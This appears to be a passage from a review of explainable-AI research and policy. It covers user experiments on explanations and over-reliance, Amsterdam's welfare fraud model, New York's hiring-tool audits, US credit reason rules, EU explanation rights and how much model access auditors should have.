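Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments, and almost all the predictions were the same, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

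The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the predictions. They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. Following it would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

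Seeing the model's formula made one large error harder for people to correct. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

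The third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for a price estimate for every apartment before mentioning the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved three quarters of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the error.

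In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting errors, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much information, so they overlooked the strange layout. This is plausible, but the experiment used only the short, two-feature formula. People may also have found an odd price more convincing when they could see how the model had calculated it. Whatever the cause, the experiment is direct evidence that warnings about unusual cases help. The evidence for asking people to make their own estimate first is weaker, because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

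### Better decisions or more agreement

Several earlier experiments had found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, even an explanation with no useful information.

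Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). After screening, each version of a task had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument for the AI's answer.

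On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Suppose an explanation adds 2 percentage points in the first case and subtracts 10 in the second. If the AI is right 84% of the time, the net effect is almost nothing:

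0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same explanation adds 1.4 points. An explanation that makes people worse at catching errors could therefore look useful in an experiment with a very accurate AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is open to this objection, because its participants saw only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

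Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious, so people learned to rely on the AI less.

One experiment tested an explanation that gave reasons for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure and for only one when it was confident. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, presumably because they also rejected some correct answers.

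Pooled results also suggest that explanations add little on average. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations compared with AI assistance alone. On the beer reviews, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, this would be about 0.4 points. An experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Bansal and colleagues' experiment could detect improvements of about two points, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one.

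The average also combines experiments with different results. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reviews some experiments in which explanations improved decisions or reduced over-reliance on the AI, and others in which they made no difference.

Specialists, too, may gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and part of it could have come from practice, since the heat maps came last.

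### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, meaning here one that relies on an irrelevant cue. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

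| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with image explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with image explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may not have helped. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

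In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. They must recognise when a highlighted area is irrelevant to the diagnosis and then conclude that the prediction is unreliable. Each clinician had little chance to learn this during the experiment, because they saw only three biased predictions.

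### Data scientists and their tools

Data scientists can misread explanations too, even though they know more about models than most users do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used an additive model, which shows a separate curve for each feature.

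The researchers had built common problems into the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they had replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as developers sometimes do when a value is missing. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of the others wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants identified two or three of six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

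Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features appear the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to mention suspicions about the model or the tool. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

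People who used the additive model read their displays more accurately, and with less mental effort, than people who used SHAP. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models over post hoc explanations, although SHAP explained a different model of similar accuracy. Survey participants also couldn't explore the data, which probably made problems harder to notice.

### Trust and reliance

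Explainability is only weakly associated with greater trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the two, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218. This means explainability accounts for just under 4% of the variation in trust.

The interval describes the average correlation across studies, and the studies differ considerably. The reported variance between them (0.009) implies that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. These figures are rough, because the paper gives slightly different results in different places and a third of its studies measured trust through interviews or observation, whose results are hard to convert into correlations.

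More trust in an AI system helps only if the system deserves it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that people could explore by talking to an assistant. People who trusted the AI more, or found its explanations more useful, were better at switching to its answer when it was right but worse at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. The two effects cancelled out. Some of this may reflect personality, because people who were more trusting in general also relied on the AI more.

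People can also find an explanation useful when it doesn't improve their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 70% of participants judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when they saw the explanations that adapted to its confidence and used phrases chosen by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only its answer and confidence. On the LSAT, the figures were 63% and 45%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

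Medical researchers often rely on users' ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, which it defines as perceived confidence in the system's competence. It lists 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only two that measured reliance, meaning willingness to hand control to the system.

### When explanations help

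An explanation is most likely to improve a decision if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem unaided. If a heat map marks one spot on a photograph of an electronic product, an inspector can look there for a defect. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts inspected 200 images this way. A larger share of the products they flagged were defective than when people used a black-box AI, and both groups took about 4.5 seconds per image. This result fits the idea that easy checking helps, but doesn't show that it was the cause.

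Many explanations are hard to check. A heat map of a chest X-ray can direct a doctor to a shadow, but she still needs the same expertise to decide whether the shadow is pneumonia. The highlighting in a review can miss the sentence that reverses the review's meaning.

The form of an explanation can also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people classified tabular data in one task and short biographies in another. Compared with no AI, the AI's advice improved accuracy on both tasks when it came with similar past cases, but not when it came with important features highlighted. Both groups had the AI's advice, so the difference probably came from the explanations.

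Predicting a system's output can also be useful in itself, for example to field workers who have to apply a decision rule from memory. *Incremental XAI* (2024) compared ways to teach people a model that predicts prices. People who learned separate explanations for different parts of the data, or a general explanation with adjustments for special cases, estimated the explanation model's output more accurately than people who learned from a single global explanation or from local explanations. Their average error was $97,500 lower, with a margin of error of $34,600.

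Transparency may help an auditor more than it helps someone deciding individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design apartments that their model would price badly because they knew its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom. An auditor has time to look for such weaknesses, but a user handling one case after another may not.

### Crowd workers, artificial tasks and short exposure

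Many of these experiments used crowd workers who had little at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers, but the review tasks took only 13 minutes on average. For their LSAT task, only 35% of recruits passed the screening and finished.

The results for neurosurgeons and other clinicians suggest that a lack of expertise isn't the only reason explanations failed to help. But these experiments were artificial too, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Suh and colleagues found that some tests with specialists had only two or three participants.

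Short experiments could understate or overstate the value of explanations. Someone who uses a system for months has more time to learn its weaknesses. But Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Experiments also tend to include many errors so that researchers can study them. Half the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from the biased model. Users may be less alert in practice if errors are rare.

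Some researchers are testing whether AI models can replace human participants, which would make experiments cheaper. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated Valerie Chen and colleagues' tasks with language models that can also process images. On the biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about whether explanations help people who find the task difficult.

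There is less evidence about explanations that language models write for their own answers. Atf and Lewis mostly cover other kinds of AI. The LSAT experiment is a useful comparison because its explanations, though written by a person, were fluent arguments for whichever answer the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, these arguments made people less accurate. A chatbot that defends a wrong answer could have the same effect. Unlike the LSAT participants, chatbot users can ask follow-up questions, but the experiment with a conversational assistant suggests that this doesn't prevent over-reliance.

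## Use by banks, employers, courts and regulators

Developers use explanations more than the people affected by their models do, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which draws on interviews with about fifty people.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) found that most organisations used explanations to help engineers debug models, and that few gave them to the people the models affect. The follow-up, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), came out of a workshop on how to change this. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of British financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because they had bought it from another company.

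A developer who is debugging a model can test an explanation by removing the suspected feature, retraining the model and seeing what changes, so a misleading explanation only wastes some of her time. A rejected applicant or a regulator usually can't run that test.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud-detection model that people could read and that treated groups equally. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and test results and describes them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

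The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each feature. It used 15 features, none of which recorded gender or nationality, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them or visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean rejection.

The city trained the model on past investigations. These are the results for the original version:

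| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that caseworkers had labelled 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group as worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of the difference between the two rates could be due to bias in the labels.

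The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure can make one group look better treated than another even when the model flags everyone in the first group who is not worth investigating. If 10% of the first group are not worth investigating and the model flags all of them, the group's figure is 10%. If 90% of the second group are not worth investigating and the model flags a sixth of them, that group's figure is 15%.

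The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

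To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

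The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues rule out equality on every measure of bias at once, but developers can still improve a poor model on several. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, which is a stronger claim than the theorems prove.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and most of the biases reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely rose. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

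Part of the failure arose because the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the biases reversed. Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the pilot's figures, so chance may have contributed.

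The model's readability didn't prevent any of this. Its curves show how it scores an applicant, but they can't show how often it is wrong about women or Dutch citizens, which depends on what investigators find. Before the pilot's results were in, the city claimed in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice and picked cases better than staff, but the pilot supported neither claim.

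### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

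If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result that fails the four-fifths rule and keep using the tool.

Using the median can also hide a gap. Suppose two equal-sized groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The ratio at the median is 0.82. If recruiters interview only the top 5% of candidates, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.60.

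Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

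In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's inspectors had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Inspectors had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have little reason to complain.

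The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and required employers to tell people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Illinois law also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

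### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees these rules, and its official interpretation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted.

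For a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

More complicated models don't award points factor by factor, but a lender can use attributions in the same way:

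1. Calculate each feature's attribution against a chosen baseline.
2. Rank the features that lowered the score, starting with the largest reduction.
3. Combine related features, such as several measures of card debt.
4. Translate the top few into standard phrases, called reason codes.

The baseline affects which reasons the applicant receives. Take someone with high income and high debt who lives outside postcode A, so that the loan model gives her 0.4 and rejects her. These are her Shapley values against each of the two comparison groups:

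| Baseline | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

With the first baseline, the notice would list her address and her debt. With the second, it would list only her address, because applicants who barely pass also have high debt. If she received the first notice, she might pay off her debt and reapply, and the lender would still refuse her. Both notices correctly list factors in the score, but only the second identifies the factor that decided the outcome.

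The CFPB gave lenders more direct advice about complex models in a 2022 circular, which warned that they can't use a technology's complexity or opacity as an excuse, a position Krieg DeVault also describes. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The 67 documents covered by Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also include a 2023 circular on the same subject. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's explicit warning to check their post hoc explanations.

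### Group gaps in lending

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. The CFPB removed the test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on the grounds that the Act doesn't authorise liability for effects alone.

The change affects lenders like the one in the loan model, which approves 40% of group X and 10% of group Y because of postcode. Under the effects test, the next question would have been whether postcode predicts repayment. Under the revised rule, the gap alone doesn't break Regulation B. An investigator would need evidence that the lender intended to discriminate, and a paired test on the group label wouldn't provide it.

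The courts may restore the test. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in May 2026. The plaintiffs' work includes helping lenders find bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), so the rule threatens their business as well as contradicting their view of the law. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

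### Model-risk guidance for banks

US bank regulators have also loosened their advice on checking models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks should test whether a model's design is sound and whether its predictions match outcomes.

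The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. So the guidance applies to a machine-learning credit score, but not to a chatbot that summarises loan files for the person making the decision.

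The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance leaves out.

In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argued that regulators may need to accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance, if banks manage the risk. They noted that common explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. This position is reasonable if other evidence, such as a model's record on new cases, can replace the missing explanation. But a refused applicant would still need a reason for that particular decision.

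### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law entitles people to more than a list of the factors behind an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, even though she had been refused. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

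The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company must provide this even if its system is complicated. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a court might accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

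The words "actually applied" create a problem for surrogate models, because a surrogate that uses different features from the system describes a procedure the company never applied. Counterfactuals avoid this problem if the company tests them on the real system, but the company could still choose a counterfactual that suits it.

In the same ruling, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

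The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. A person can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU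 law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is unclear whether its date has also changed. But it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

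### How much access auditors should have

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to a model's internals and documentation as well as permission to query it. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing them. She can also train the model further to find out whether it still has abilities that earlier training suppressed, and use the training data and the developer's own test results to identify where problems are likely.

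Companies have serious reasons to resist giving outsiders access to their models. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get the weights back. Each person with access is another possible source of a leak. Details of a model's design and training data are also valuable to competitors, and the training data may contain personal information that the company can't lawfully share.

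Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy. The auditor could run tests through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under a contract with penalties for leaks. These measures reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, so the case for full access is strongest for systems that could do the most harm.

Amsterdam used a version of this arrangement because data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic comparisons on three datasets, before and after the correction. The totals revealed the reversal in the pilot, but the work was slow and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The journalists also had to trust that the totals were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering.

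A regulator that can legally demand information has less need to trust the organisation it is investigating. European data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for an investigation, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. American courts have sometimes accepted much less disclosure. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the manufacturer kept secret how it weighted the factors, provided that the judges received written warnings about the scores' limitations.

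More access to a model doesn't guarantee a better audit. In the blind audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that used a model's internals helped with the models that were easiest to audit but slightly worsened results on the hardest. The access an auditor needs also depends on the question. An auditor can measure a gap in hiring rates from decision records, without the model's weights, but New York's inspectors often didn't know which employers had a tool to audit.
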